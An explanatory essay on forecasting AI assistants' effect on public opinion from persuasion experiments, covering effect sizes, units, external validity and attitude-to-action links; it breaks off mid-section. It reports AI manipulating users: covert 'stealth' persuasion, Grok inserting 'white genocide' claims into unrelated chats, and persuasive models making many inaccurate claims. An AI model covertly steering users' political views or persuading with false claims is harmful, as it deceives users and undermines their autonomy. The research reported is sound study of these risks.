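# Estimating the effect of AI assistants on public opinion from persuasion experiments

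## From an online experiment to a forecast about a population

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chatbots that run on large language models, programs that generate text in reply to a user's messages. Political scientists and psychologists have run many experiments in which they instruct such a system to change a person's mind about a political issue through conversation. One conversation can move the average answer by ten points or more on a 100-point scale, which is a large effect for this field. Forecasters want to know how far the opinion of a whole population would move once people use persuasive assistants in everyday life, and the experiments do not measure this directly.

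The two numbers can be very different. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured something close to each of them in one pool of 3,160 American voters, using the topic of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to every citizen. A single conversation devoted to the policy, in which a chatbot openly argued against the participant's position (overt persuasion), moved support by 21 percentage points toward the chatbot's side. Eight weeks with an assistant that slipped arguments into conversations about other things (stealth persuasion) moved support by 1 percentage point, a difference small enough to be chance. Any forecast of AI's effect on public opinion has to explain gaps like this one, because starting from the wrong number would make the forecast wrong by a factor of about twenty.

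### How a persuasion experiment works

Most of the evidence comes from survey experiments, in which paid participants receive a message as part of a questionnaire and answer questions soon afterwards. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, which followed a typical procedure.

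The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant passed a short writing test, read a consent form that mentioned a possible conversation with an AI model, and received one political issue at random. Participants then rated their agreement with three statements about that issue on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their ratings in a text box. The researchers randomly assigned them either to talk with an AI that tried to persuade them (the treatment group) or to have no persuasive conversation (the control group). In the treatment group, the model argued for a side the researchers had chosen in advance. Participants had to stay for two turns to be paid and could continue for up to ten. On average they stayed for seven turns, or about nine minutes. Everyone then rated the same statements again.

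The persuasion effect is the average second rating in the treatment group minus the average second rating in the control group. If the treatment group ended at 60 and the control group at 50, the effect would be 10 scale points, a scale point being one point of movement in the average answer on a 0 to 100 scale. (Hackenburg and colleagues call this unit a percentage point, a term better kept for changes in the share of people who hold a view or take an action.)

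The experiment needs a control group because people change their ratings for reasons unrelated to the argument, such as second thoughts or a careless click. Comparing each person's second rating with the first would count those changes as persuasion, while the control group shows how large they are. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair because, with thousands of people in each, the groups start out alike on average in age, party, stubbornness and every other trait, including those nobody measured. The first rating mainly makes the estimate more precise. Dropouts can bias the comparison if one group loses more people than the other, or different kinds of people. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of Hackenburg and colleagues' participants left after assignment, and the main results held when the researchers used those people's first ratings in place of the missing second ones.

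What the control group does varies from study to study. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), it used the same chat window to discuss a neutral topic such as recycling or artificial sweeteners, so chatting with an AI could not by itself explain the result. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), control participants on one issue watched a video unrelated to politics, and the software kept everyone on the page for at least 30 seconds. This minimum time is a small example of forced exposure, a design in which participants have to receive the message even if they would never have encountered it on their own.

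Forced exposure is a sensible way to compare models or arguments, but it measures only the effect of a conversation given that the conversation takes place. Velez and colleagues note this limitation in the whole literature. Hackenburg and colleagues note it in their own results, writing that it is unclear how far people would sustain demanding political discussions with an AI outside a survey. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, which concerns chatbots that correct false beliefs, goes further and argues that measuring short-term attitude change in randomized trials is not enough to understand how such persuasion works.

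### The people assigned and the people reached

Outside a questionnaire, many of the people a persuader targets never see or hear the message. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, an introductory guide from a network of researchers who run experiments on politics and government, gives an example in which 100 of 200 people are assigned to treatment but only 80 of those take it. The assignment effect (also called the intention-to-treat effect) is the difference in average outcomes between all 100 people assigned to treatment and the other 100, whether or not they took it. Comparing the 80 treated people with the 120 untreated ones would mix the effect of the treatment with other differences between the groups, because the 20 who did not comply probably differ from the rest.

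There is a better way to recover the effect among the reached, meaning the effect on people who received the message because they were assigned to it. EGAP's *10 Types of Treatment Effect You Should Know About* defines it as

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D(1) − D(0) = 1],

the average difference between a person's outcome with the treatment and without it, among people who take the treatment if assigned to it and otherwise do not. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one person, but the average follows from a division:

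effect among the reached = assignment effect ÷ increase in the share reached.

Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare call this the Bloom result, which applies when nobody in the control group gets the treatment. If the 100 people above finished 4 points ahead of the control group on average, the effect among the 80 would be 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5 points. The division is valid only if assignment changes opinions solely by delivering the message and nobody avoids the message because they were assigned to it.

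In the stealth experiment, the assignment effect was 0.034 standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out people's answers are that allows comparison between scales. Assignment raised the share of people who had at least one conversation containing the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the effect by this increase gives Velez and colleagues' estimate for the people reached, 0.068 SD. Limited reach therefore explains only a factor of two in a roughly tenfold gap.

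In a survey experiment, nearly everyone assigned to a conversation has it, so the effect of being assigned is almost the same as the effect of having the conversation. The two effects differ more in a population, where many people never bring up the subject with an assistant. The assignment effect is closer to what a forecaster needs, because if a company rewrote its assistant's instructions, the change in national opinion would be an average over everyone, including those people.

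### What a forecast has to specify

A forecast of how much AI will change public opinion has to specify whose opinion, on what issue, by when, and compared with what alternative scenario. Druckman, a political scientist, reviewed the research on persuasion, found few general results, and proposed sorting studies by their actors, treatments, outcomes and settings, which a forecast also needs to specify.

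The people in the experiments are volunteers who agreed to take a survey. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compared transcripts and found Prolific participants more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who arrived through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The issues are selected too. For their first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues chose issues with moderate initial support, so opinion could move in either direction. Opinion on a question that divides the parties may have less room to move. The measured effect also depends on when people are asked. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, support for an immigration policy rose by about 13 percentage points, but the increase had shrunk to about 5 points some five weeks later.

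The alternative world is the easiest item to forget. A control group that chats about recycling represents a world in which nobody argues for the policy, and real voters do not live in such a world. In that same experiment, some participants talked with a chatbot, others watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for the same policy, and a control group watched something unrelated. Relative to the control group, the chatbot moved opinion by 0.36 points on a five-point scale and the video by 0.35. From these data, a forecaster could correctly report a substantial effect of AI compared with no persuasion, or roughly no effect compared with a campaign that gets the same people to watch the video.

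### Receiving and accepting

Political scientists modeled this problem long before chatbots. *Information, Values, and Opinion* (Zaller, 1991) divides opinion change into two steps. A person first receives a message, which means encountering and understanding it, and then accepts or rejects it. Zaller's 1992 book, *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, expanded this into the receive-accept-sample model. *John Zaller's RAS Model*, a one-page summary, lists the model's axioms. People who are more engaged with an issue are more likely to receive messages about it. People resist arguments that conflict with their predispositions, but only to the extent that they know enough to notice the conflict. When people answer a survey question, they average over the considerations that come to mind most easily, which tend to be recent ones.

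The last axiom applies directly to survey experiments. A participant who answers a minute after the chat has the chatbot's arguments fresh in mind, so part of the measured effect may reflect what is easiest to recall rather than a settled change of view.

Under the first two axioms, attentive citizens hear more political messages but also resist more of them, while inattentive citizens would be easier to persuade if messages reached them. The evidence that attentive citizens hear more is better than the evidence that they resist more. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, tested both claims on the 1988 Canadian election, in which the main issue was a free trade agreement with the United States. Among the most politically aware third of voters, 65% knew where the parties stood, compared with 30% of the least aware third. But among voters who had received the messages, the more aware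 were no better at matching their opinions to their predispositions, and over the campaign the least aware moved about as much as the most aware. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, conceded a good deal to his critics but maintained that the core model still works. Velez and colleagues draw on this tradition when they suggest that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the hardest to persuade. The Canadian result is a reason to treat that suggestion as tentative.

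Of the two steps, reception and acceptance, a survey experiment on AI persuasion measures only acceptance, because it exposes participants to the AI's messages. Chen and colleagues built their study around this limitation and also accounted for the cost of getting voters to talk to a chatbot.

### A working equation

A forecaster can keep the pieces apart by writing the change in a population's average opinion, D, as a product:

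D = R × T × S × M × N

- R is reach, the share of the population that receives a persuasive message at least once in the period.
- T is the effect of one conversation in a survey experiment, and D comes out in whatever unit T is in.
- S is the ratio of the effect of a conversation in ordinary use to T, and so a numerical summary of external validity, the degree to which a result holds for other people, messages, outcomes and settings.
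- M is a multiplier for dose (how many messages a reached person gets, and how long and forceful they are) and persistence (how much of the effect remains at the date of interest); it can be above or below one.
- N is the share of the effect left after opposing messages and people's own resistance have had their influence, which turns a gross effect into a net one.

The equation is bookkeeping, and it can mislead in two ways.

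Multiplying average reception by average acceptance can give the wrong forecast, because the two may be correlated across people. Suppose a population consists of three equal groups. In the most attentive group, 90% receive a message and 10% of those accept it. The figures are 50% and 40% in the middle group, and 10% and 70% in the least attentive. The message persuades 9%, 20% and 7% of the three groups, or 12% overall, but multiplying the averages (50% and 40%) gives 20%. If the heaviest users of an assistant are also the ones who trust it most, multiplying averages instead gives too low a number.

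The other danger is counting a discount twice, because a single study may already combine several factors. The stealth effect of 0.034 SD is about a tenth of the 0.36 SD that one overt conversation produced, but that tenth reflects more than S. The 0.034 SD is an average that includes people whom the arguments never reached, so it already includes R. It also includes M, because it reflects eight weeks of repeated mentions and whatever fading occurred between them, and some of N, because participants kept reading the news and talking to their friends. Entering the tenth as S and multiplying by R again would make the forecast too small. Using the effect among the people reached removes R, but it relies on the assumptions behind the division and still includes M and some of N.

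### Three routes of influence

The factors take different values depending on who is doing the persuading, if anyone is.

A provider could steer its own assistant to influence users' opinions. Velez and colleagues illustrate this worry with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which in May 2025 began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A provider could reach its whole user base without recruiting anyone, but those users came for something else. The provider can wait for a natural opening, which makes the message rare and brief, or force the subject, as Grok did, which users will notice.

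An outside actor, such as a campaign or a foreign government, could run its own persuasive chatbots. Groups with modest means could build them. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open model, trained a second model to pick its most persuasive replies, and raised its effect from about 6 scale points to about 9, which matched a much larger commercial system from 2024. These conversations can resemble the ones in the experiments, but it is hard to get people to take part. When Chen and colleagues advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered a dollar for a conversation, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 of them, under 1%, wrote at least two messages. They calculated that showing it to 130 million American adults would yield about 57,000 votes. The calculation uses the survey's effect size for people who answer an advertisement and makes no deduction for opponents' responses,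 so S and N in the equation are both one.

The remaining route is unintentional persuasion. People ask assistants about candidates and policies, and the answers may lean one way because of the material a model learned from or the sources it retrieves. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes language models as increasingly replacing search engines for finding information, which would expose more people to such answers every year. Reception is hardly an obstacle, since the user asked. But the experiments above are a poor guide to T, because their models were instructed to persuade, and because the relevant comparison is with the search results the same person would otherwise have read, which may also be slanted.

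## Effect sizes, their scales and the step from attitude to action

Most forecasts start from T, the effect of one conversation in a survey experiment. Published values range from about 3 to more than 20, partly because the effect really differs between models, issues and audiences, and partly because papers use different units and compare the AI with different alternatives.

### What the main experiments found

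The broadest evidence comes from the British experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science*, which covered 19 language models and 707 political issues. In the average condition, a conversation moved opinion by 9.4 scale points relative to the control group. Some participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. This moved opinion by 6.1 scale points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by 2.9 more, so the message alone had about two thirds of the conversation's effect. The researchers also estimated that combining the best model, instructions, training and personal information could move opinion by 15.9 scale points on average, and by 26.1 among people who disagreed at the start.

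Elections are a harder test. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had 2,306 Americans talk with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the months before the 2024 presidential election. They ran similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before the 2025 elections in those countries. Participants rated their preference between the two main candidates on a 0 to 100 scale before and after three rounds of conversation. The groups whose AI argued for opposite candidates ended up 2.9 scale points apart in the United States, 10.0 in Canada and 9.9 in Poland.

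These figures are not directly comparable with the 9.4 from the British experiments, because Lin and colleagues measured the gap between two AIs persuading people in opposite directions, with no neutral group. If the two AIs were equally persuasive, each moved opinion by about half the gap, or 1.4 scale points in the United States and 5 in Canada and Poland.

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le compared AI with campaign advertising. They tested seven leading 2025 models with 19,145 people on a $15 minimum wage and on in-state college tuition for immigrants without legal status. On tuition, a conversation raised the share of supporters by 20.3 percentage points on average, and a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, a conversation arguing against the increase lowered the share by 13.6 points. The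 video for that issue failed to display, so the researchers estimated its effect at 5.9 points by reweighting results from an earlier experiment to match the new sample.

The AI's lead over the videos is statistically solid, but the two treatments differed greatly in length. The videos ran for 30 to 60 seconds, while the median conversation had seven turns and 614 words from the chatbot. The earlier study by Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between an older model and human persuasion in a similar setting, and Chen, Kalla and Le attribute the change to more capable models.

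*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with stronger human persuaders. Across four experiments, 6,923 British participants had 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was a person or a machine. Ordinary survey workers moved opinion by 4.7 scale points relative to a chat about a neutral topic. Professional canvassers from a fundraising firm moved it by 6.9 points, the best performers from an online persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The AI models moved it by about 13 points. The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for eight hours on average and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After two further sessions with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place, the debaters moved opinion by 9.7 points, an improvement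 small enough to be due to chance.

These people exchanged typed messages with strangers, and the software stopped them from pasting prepared answers. Canvassers normally talk to people in person. The experiment shows that AI is better at typed argument with someone who has agreed to it, and conversations with chatbots also take this form. It does not show how AI would compare with a friend, a doctor or a canvasser at the door.

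### Scale points and percentage points

An average can rise from 60 to 70 on a 0 to 100 scale because everyone moves from 60 to 70, without anyone changing sides, or because one person in ten jumps from 0 to 100. The effect is 10 scale points in both cases, but support rises only in the second, by 10 percentage points.

The papers label their units inconsistently. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, like the *Science* study, use "percentage points" for a change in an average, while Chen, Kalla and Le report a 20.3-percentage-point change in the share of supporters as "0.203 scale points".

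One effect can produce very different numbers depending on the unit. Velez and colleagues found that the overt conversation about universal basic income had an effect of 0.36 SD, or 0.49 points on the five-point scale that participants used. That scale has four steps from 1 to 5, so each step equals 25 points on a 0 to 100 scale, and 0.49 steps is about 12 points. When the answers are divided into support and non-support, the effect is 21 percentage points.

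A little algebra shows where the larger number comes from. For an answer Y between 1 and 5,

average of Y = 1 + P(Y ≥ 2) + P(Y ≥ 3) + P(Y ≥ 4) + P(Y ≥ 5),

where P is the share of people who answer at or above each level. A change in the average is therefore the sum of the changes in these four shares. Here the shares must have moved by about 49 percentage points in total, or 12 at each of the four boundaries on average, which is the effect in scale points. The boundary between support and non-support took 21 of the 49, leaving about 9 for each of the others. Opinion moved most at the place where the researchers cut the scale. This is unsurprising, since the chatbot argued against each participant's existing position and so pushed people toward that boundary.

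Lin and colleagues also asked participants how they would vote if the election were held that day, so their results can be read in both units.

| Experiment | Comparison | Average answer (scale points) | Share of people (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, basic income | AI against control | 12 | 21 |
| Lin and colleagues, United States | AI for Harris against AI for Trump | 2.9 | 3.1 for Harris, 2.2 for Trump |
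| Lin and colleagues, Canada | AI for Carney against AI for Poilievre | 10.0 | 8.4 for Carney, 9.8 for Poilievre |
| Lin and colleagues, Poland | AI for Trzaskowski against AI for Nawrocki | 9.9 | 9.5 for Trzaskowski, 6.3 for Nawrocki |

In this table, one scale point corresponds to anywhere from 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points, so no general conversion exists. The wording of the vote question also affects the result. The Polish figures refer to the first round, which had many candidates. When the researchers asked the same people, after the same conversations, about a runoff between the two leading candidates, the gap for Nawrocki was twice as large, at 13.3 percentage points.

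Standard deviations also pose a problem, because they depend on how much people in the sample disagree. The same movement of 0.49 steps would be a larger effect in SD on an issue where most people gave similar answers. To estimate how many people will support a policy, a forecaster needs the raw answers, or at least the share of people near the boundary between opposing and supporting it. A forecaster who has only an average is safer forecasting an average.

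### What makes a conversation more persuasive

The number of factual claims a model makes is the best predictor of how much it persuades. In the *Science* experiments, the researchers randomly gave models one of several sets of instructions, such as telling stories, appealing to the participant's moral values, or providing facts and evidence. The instruction to provide facts worked best, with an effect of 10.6 scale points, compared with 8.3 for the instruction to simply be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The later experiments with debaters fit the same pattern. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, in replies that averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. Debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half.

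Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues then limited the AI to the debaters' speed and message length. Under these limits, it made about 12 claims per conversation, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This is the strongest causal evidence for the role of information, although the limits changed the length and timing of messages as well as the number of claims.

When Lin and colleagues forbade the AI to use facts, the gap between the two candidates' AIs fell from 10.0 to 4.2 scale points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. One referee called the instruction "extremely lobotomizing" and objected that it also banned reasoning and critical thinking (*Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the file of reviews and replies that *Nature* published with the article). Some of the drop may therefore come from making the AI worse at arguing in general.

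Chen, Kalla and Le tested the instruction to provide facts that had worked in the *Science* study. It made Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok more persuasive but roughly halved the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5, from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points. In their transcripts, attitude change was strongly associated with urging people to take some concrete action, but hardly at all with citing sources and numbers. Those associations are weak evidence about causes, since a chatbot may suggest calling a senator only once a person already seems convinced. The GPT-5 result is stronger evidence because it comes from an experiment. It suggests that an instruction that worked on one generation of models can backfire on the next, so a forecast should not assume that every persuader knows how to make a model as persuasive as it can be.

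Claims do not have to be true to persuade. In the *Science* experiments, 30% of the claims made by the most persuasive combinations of model and method were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition. But the inaccuracy does not seem to be what persuades people, because a model told to fabricate information made somewhat more inaccurate claims and was no more persuasive. Participants in the later experiments could hardly detect inaccuracy, as the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with their sense that their partner had made things up.

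A model's training affects its persuasiveness more than its size does. In the *Science* study, a model built with ten times the computing power was estimated to be about 1.6 scale points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, which OpenAI released seven months apart with different final training, differed by 3.5 points. Training specifically for persuasion added 2.3 points to open models that started from 7.3, but only 0.6 on average to leading commercial models. Tailoring arguments to a participant's views or background added 0.4. So far, personal data has contributed little compared with the general ability to produce a lot of relevant material quickly, despite the common fear that AI will persuade by exploiting what it knows about each user.

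The issue and the audience may matter more than any of this. Lin and colleagues also ran an experiment in Massachusetts on a ballot measure to legalize psychedelics. Among voters without extreme views, those who talked to an AI arguing for the measure ended up 22.7 scale points apart from those whose AI argued against it, about eight times the gap between the Harris and Trump groups. The researchers tentatively suggest that people had already heard a great deal about Trump, and to a lesser extent Harris, so additional facts changed little. Their regression results are consistent with this. In the Harris-Trump experiment, a model based mainly on people's preference before the conversation explained 94% of the variation in their preference afterwards, compared with about 79% in the Canadian and Polish experiments. American preferences were more settled, and many participants were already at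 one end of the scale and could move in only one direction.

Participants were not randomly assigned to countries, so polarization or the number of parties could also explain the difference between them. Smaller comparisons point the same way, though. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, people who were more involved in politics were persuaded less. AI outperformed human persuaders by 7.0 scale points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and by 5.4 among those who knew more. A value of T estimated from an obscure policy is a poor starting point for forecasting a presidential race.

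### From attitudes to petitions and donations

Elections and referendums depend on what people do, and a person can change an answer on a scale without acting any differently. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* directly tests the link between attitude and action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults in two experiments. An AI tried to persuade each participant in the treatment group to sign a real petition, on subjects ranging from nuclear disarmament to pig welfare. Afterwards participants could open the petition on a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive messages from the organization behind it, and sign. The researchers counted participants as having signed only if they completed every step.

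The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Each point here means one more signature per hundred people. Effects on money were smaller. In the first experiment, participants gave the organization an average of 8 pence more from their bonus. They also clicked a screen slightly more often to raise money for it, but that result depended on a single petition.

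The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not consistently produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second, neither distinguishable from zero. Providing facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst of the eight for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points. The best strategy for getting signatures, which let the model choose freely among all the techniques, raised signing by 23.7 points.

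These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. With 15 data points, a correlation of 0.05 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight points, a correlation of 0.18 has one from about −0.6 to 0.8. Both intervals include fairly strong relationships. All eight strategies also had similar effects on signing, so there was little variation for anything to correlate with. The correlations compare averages across versions of the chatbot, and every version in the second experiment raised signing, so we cannot tell from them whether the people who changed their minds were the people who signed.

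A further analysis found that the effect on attitudes was concentrated among people who did not support the petition beforehand, and the effect on signing among people who did. Lin and colleagues saw a similar division in the American election. Their AIs changed candidate preference mostly among the opposing candidate's supporters, and raised the stated likelihood of voting among supporters of the candidate they argued for by two to three points on a 0 to 100 scale. Instructing the AIs to discourage opponents from voting had no detectable effect.

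A forecast therefore needs separate values of T for opinion and for action. If we estimated action by multiplying the attitude effect by a fixed rate, we would miss supporters who act without changing their minds and count people who change their minds but never act.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues studied the same question with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity Save the Children for seven years. Participants received a £1 bonus that they could keep or donate to the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7. Most of the difference came from people giving more, as the share who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. The headline claim that AI was three times as effective is correct for the increase in the average donation but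 would be misleading for the number of donors.

### What cheap actions reveal about votes

Some participants gave their email address or real money within minutes of talking to a chatbot. These results rule out one sceptical reading of the attitude experiments, that people move a slider but would never give up even something small for the cause.

A vote differs from a petition signature in ways that mostly make it harder to influence. Participants could sign the petition with one click, just after the chatbot had asked them to. An election may come weeks after a conversation, with many other messages in between, and voting can take an hour. Voters also have to choose one candidate over the others, while signing one petition doesn't require rejecting another. Participants in the petition study did face such a choice in one outcome, where they could leave the money they had raised with the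 petition's organization or switch it to a different charity. The conversations raised the share who left it by 11.3 percentage points. But few people have the lasting loyalty to the other charity that many voters have to a party.

None of these experiments measured actual votes. Lin and colleagues told participants the purpose of the study before election day, to avoid affecting the result, and relied on what people said they would do. In the review file, a referee warned that turning a shift of two or three points on a scale into a claim about election outcomes could be an overreach, especially in a national race full of competing messages. The researchers replied by citing the stated vote choices and argued that such models could have a meaningful influence if deployed at large scale. Both positions are reasonable, and the effect on an election would depend on how many voters talked to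 the models. The American figures imply a change of one or two percentage points in stated votes among people who have the conversation. That would matter in a close state if most voters had it, but would be undetectable if one in a hundred did.

### Answers given to please the researcher

Participants who rate a statement, talk with someone who argues for it, and then rate it again can easily guess what the study is about. Some may then give the answer they think the researcher wants, which psychologists call a demand effect. Nature Asia (2025) reported that participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. Participants may also stick to their first rating to seem consistent, which would make the measured effect smaller.

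The best evidence against a pure demand effect is that some of the change lasts. In the *Science* experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If politeness toward a researcher wears off within a month and real persuasion does not grow over time, at least that share of the immediate effect was real. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues make the same argument from an effect still detectable five to ten months later, but it had shrunk to 1.9 scale points by then, so it establishes a much smaller minimum. The argument could fail if people remember their earlier answer and repeat it, because a polite answer may then last as long as a sincere one.

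Differences between versions of the AI provide a second check on demand effects. Participants who talked with the two releases of GPT-4o faced the same questions and could tell equally well which answer was wanted, yet one release moved them 3.5 scale points more than the other. Canadians whose AI was forbidden to use facts still knew which candidate it favored, but they moved less than half as far as those whose AI could use facts. Politeness alone would not produce these gaps, unless people feel more obliged to agree with a better argument. Demand effects are also a smaller worry when a study compares AI with debaters than when it compares AI with no persuasion, because they should inflate the AI's and the debaters' effects about equally.

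Measuring petition signatures and donations is less of a safeguard than one might expect against participants trying to please the researchers. Signing a petition takes more effort than giving a rating, but a participant shown a petition in a survey could still sign because the researchers seem to want it. The signature is still real, and the organization gains a supporter's email address whatever the motive. A rating given only to please the researchers has no such value, because it records an opinion the person does not hold.

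None of these studies measured the demand effect directly. A study could do this by telling a randomly chosen group of participants which result the researchers hoped for and seeing how far their answers moved. Until one does, the immediate effect is best treated as an upper estimate of how much opinion changed in the conversation. The true change is unlikely to be close to zero, given the evidence from follow-ups and comparisons between models.

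## Whether survey experiments predict effects outside the survey

To use a value of T from a survey experiment, a forecaster also needs S, the ratio of a conversation's effect in ordinary use to its effect in the survey. Egami and Hartman (2023), in *Elements of External Validity*, sort the reasons why results fail to carry over into four dimensions: people, treatments, outcomes and settings. An experiment on a group of people P in a setting c estimates

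E_P[Y(z=1, c) − Y(z=0, c)],

the average difference between the outcome Y with the message (z = 1) and without it (z = 0). The forecaster wants

E_P′[Y′(z′=1, c′) − Y′(z′=0, c′)],

where the primes mark the people, outcome, message and setting that the forecast is about. S is the second quantity divided by the first.

Researchers can close some of these gaps by reweighting participants. If a sample has too few older voters, for example, they can give more weight to the ones it has. This works only for characteristics that vary within the experiment. Nobody in a survey experiment on AI persuasion came across the chatbot's argument while asking for something unrelated, such as a recipe, so reweighting can't show how participants would have responded in that situation. Egami and Hartman also distinguish generalizing the size of an effect, which is necessary for forecasting opinion change, from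 generalizing its sign, which requires much weaker assumptions.

### People

Participants in online experiments are volunteers who do not resemble the general public, and critics often raise this first. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, used 101,745 responses to compare 27 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples with repeats on Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small online tasks for pay. Earlier work had found similar average effects in these pairs, so the new analysis tested whether effects also matched within subgroups defined by age, education, gender, ideology, party and race. Effects differed significantly between the two samples in 15% of 393 subgroup comparisons, but no comparison showed significant effects in opposite directions in the two samples.

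The likely reason is that the effects varied little from person to person. Within a given experiment, young and old people, or Democrats and Republicans, mostly responded to a similar degree. If everyone responds alike, it hardly matters who is in the sample. This suggests that using paid online participants is one of the smaller problems with the AI experiments.

There are two reasons not to entirely dismiss the concern that survey participants respond differently from the wider public. First, everyone in the treatment group of an ordinary survey experiment gets the same material, while a conversation depends on how much the participant puts into it, so its effects may vary more between people. Chen and colleagues' finding that Prolific participants were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people recruited through advertisements is consistent with this. Second, both of the samples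 that Coppock and colleagues compared consisted of people who agree to take surveys. Their analysis also held treatments, outcomes and settings constant, so it cannot show whether a message that works in a survey works elsewhere.

### Why experiments find more persuasion than surveys of real campaigns

In 1959, Carl Hovland, an American psychologist who had studied the effects of army films in the Second World War, discussed the gap between persuasion experiments and real campaigns. In many experiments, a third to a half or more of the audience changed their opinions. Surveys that followed voters through real campaigns found far less change. One estimate for the 1940 presidential election was about 5%.

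Hovland (1959), in *Reconciling conflicting results derived from experimental and survey studies of attitude change*, argued that experiments and surveys produced different results because they observed different situations. An experimenter has a captive audience that includes people who disagree with the message. In ordinary life people mostly expose themselves to messages they already agree with, which leaves little room for their opinions to change. Experimenters usually measure opinions soon after the message, and survey researchers much later, when people have had time to talk with friends who may draw them back to their earlier views. Experimenters also tend to pick issues on which opinions can change, while surveys of campaigns concern long-held loyalties. One difference could instead make the effects found in surveys larger, because a survey can capture the effect of an entire campaign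 and an experiment usually tests a single message.

Most of this list applies to AI survey experiments, which require participants to have a conversation and question them immediately afterwards. Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment also used issues chosen so that opinions had room to change. Hovland's point about self-selection applies less well, because someone who opens an assistant to plan a holiday has not chosen to receive a political message. If politics does come up, the audience may therefore include many people who disagree with the message.

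### The same facts in a survey and in the news

Hovland compared separate bodies of research that differed in many ways at once. In *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?*, Barabas and Jerit (2010) made a closer comparison. They ran survey experiments just before real government announcements that would put the same facts in the news. In spring 2007, the trustees of Medicare, the American health insurance program for older people, were due to report on its finances. Two survey companies gave randomly chosen participants a short text explaining that Medicare's trust fund would run out in 2018, while the fund for Social Security, the public pension program, would not run out until 2040. The researchers surveyed the public after the trustees' announcement on April 23. The announcement produced 54 newspaper and television stories over five weeks. They repeated the study in 2008 with a new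 citizenship test for immigrants.

In the survey experiments, the texts increased the share of people who knew the relevant fact by 17 percentage points on average and changed related beliefs, such as the belief that Medicare was in crisis, by 7 points. The real announcements had no detectable effect on the public as a whole. In one of the Medicare surveys, 47% answered the factual question correctly before the news and 45% afterwards. Barabas and Jerit then looked at people who had probably seen the coverage, based on their news source or, in one survey, on whether they had a college degree. Knowledge rose 11 points more in this group than among other people, but beliefs moved only 1 point more.

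These results suggest that survey effects should be scaled down by different amounts for different outcomes. Among people exposed to the news, knowledge rose about two thirds as much as in the survey, and beliefs shifted less than a fifth as much. The second ratio is very uncertain. Based on the researchers' standard errors, the 95% confidence interval for the average belief effect runs from about 6 points in the wrong direction to 9 points in the expected one, so an effect as large as the survey's remains possible. Barabas and Jerit describe the differences between the survey and news effects as substantively large but statistically marginal. People also chose their own news sources, so the exposed and unexposed groups may have differed in other ways.

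Jerit, Barabas and Clifford (2013), in *Comparing Contemporaneous Laboratory and Field Experiments on Media Effects*, removed that last problem by randomly assigning people to a laboratory or a field experiment. The 12,000 people, split evenly between the two, were registered voters around Tallahassee, Florida, who did not subscribe to the local newspaper. In the laboratory, the treatment group read four articles from the paper, mostly about the governor's plans to cut public employees' benefits and jobs, and answered questions straight away. In the field, the treatment group received a free Sunday subscription that delivered the same articles, and then a questionnaire in the mail shortly afterwards. A control group in each setting answered the same questions without the articles or the subscription.

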